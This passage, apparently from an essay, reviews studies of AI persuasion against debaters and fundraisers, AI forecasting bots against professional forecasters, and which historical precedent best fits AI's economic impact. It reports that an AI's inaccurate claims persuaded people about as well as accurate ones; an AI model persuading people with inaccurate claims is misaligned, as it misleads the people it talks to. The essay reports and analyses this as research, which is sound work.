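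The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI system that had beaten them, which helped only a little. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its normal messages had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the restriction. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

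In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with AI or with a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

None of this tests the exact prediction. People lose nothing by changing a survey answer, and they often happily give a few pence to charity. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus. A fair test would require persuading people to do themselves real harm, and ethics boards are unlikely to approve that.

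Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning has held up less well than their prediction. If people were already near the limit of persuasion, world-champion debaters should not have lost to AI so clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but say this matters in few areas, yet AI won these debates largely because it was fast.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Outside a paid study, AI also has to get people to talk with it for a quarter of an hour. AI's advantage in one conversation is therefore weak evidence of how much it will change a society's opinions.

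The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but narrowly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

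Other comparisons are harder to interpret, and several come from people with a stake in the answer. de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI level with skilled human forecasters in July. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new AI systems with human results from 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims of equality based on past events, since information about the outcome can leak into the test.

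In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls this prediction a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best people and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if it keeps improving, their argument about human limits becomes doubtful. He expects to know which within a year or two of July 2026.

Better AI forecasters might eventually help societies adapt, but their good results so far are on questions that resolve within months. Alexander asked two of them how likely it was that America and China would make a treaty to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres, and they answered 1 and 2.2 percent. He supports such a treaty and decided that the question was too unusual for them, though he admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged him. He may be right about the question,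 because nobody has a record of scored forecasts on changes that take decades.

### Capability scores and the choice of precedent

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since used more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and hired 55 percent more radiologists. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. He had predicted what hospitals would do from what AI would be able to do, without using a precedent for how institutions respond to new technology.

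Forecasters who were right about AI's abilities could make the same mistake. Someone could correctly extend the trend in benchmark scores without having any view about electricity or the internet. If Karger and colleagues are right, experts disagree mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, so a good record of predicting capability is relevant only to the smaller part of the dispute.

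Revenue comes closer, because it shows customers are paying. But even if every dollar came from Americans, $100 billion a year would be only about a third of one percent of the American economy. Strong sales also fit more than one precedent, since electric motors had sold well by 1919 while productivity in American factories had hardly changed.

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on growth or jobs by now. This is weak evidence about which precedent to use, because almost all the precedents imply the same result. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a 15-year lag, like the internet's, and a 40-year lag, like electricity's. The probability of no large effect four years after ChatGPT might be 95 percent under the first and 99 percent under the second. After seeing no such effect, the forecaster should shift the weights from 50:50 to about 49:51.

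A more revealing question would be whether half of large hospitals will have changed who signs off scans by 2032. If the forecaster puts the chance at 60 percent if AI follows the internet's lag and 10 percent if it follows electricity's, a yes would favour the internet's lag by six to one, and a no would favour electricity's by a little more than two to one. The closest test in Todd's list is the share of work tasks done with AI's help, which most people forecast at 4 percent and which turned out to be 5.7 percent. Forecasters were again too slow, but that question measures diffusion, not adaptation.
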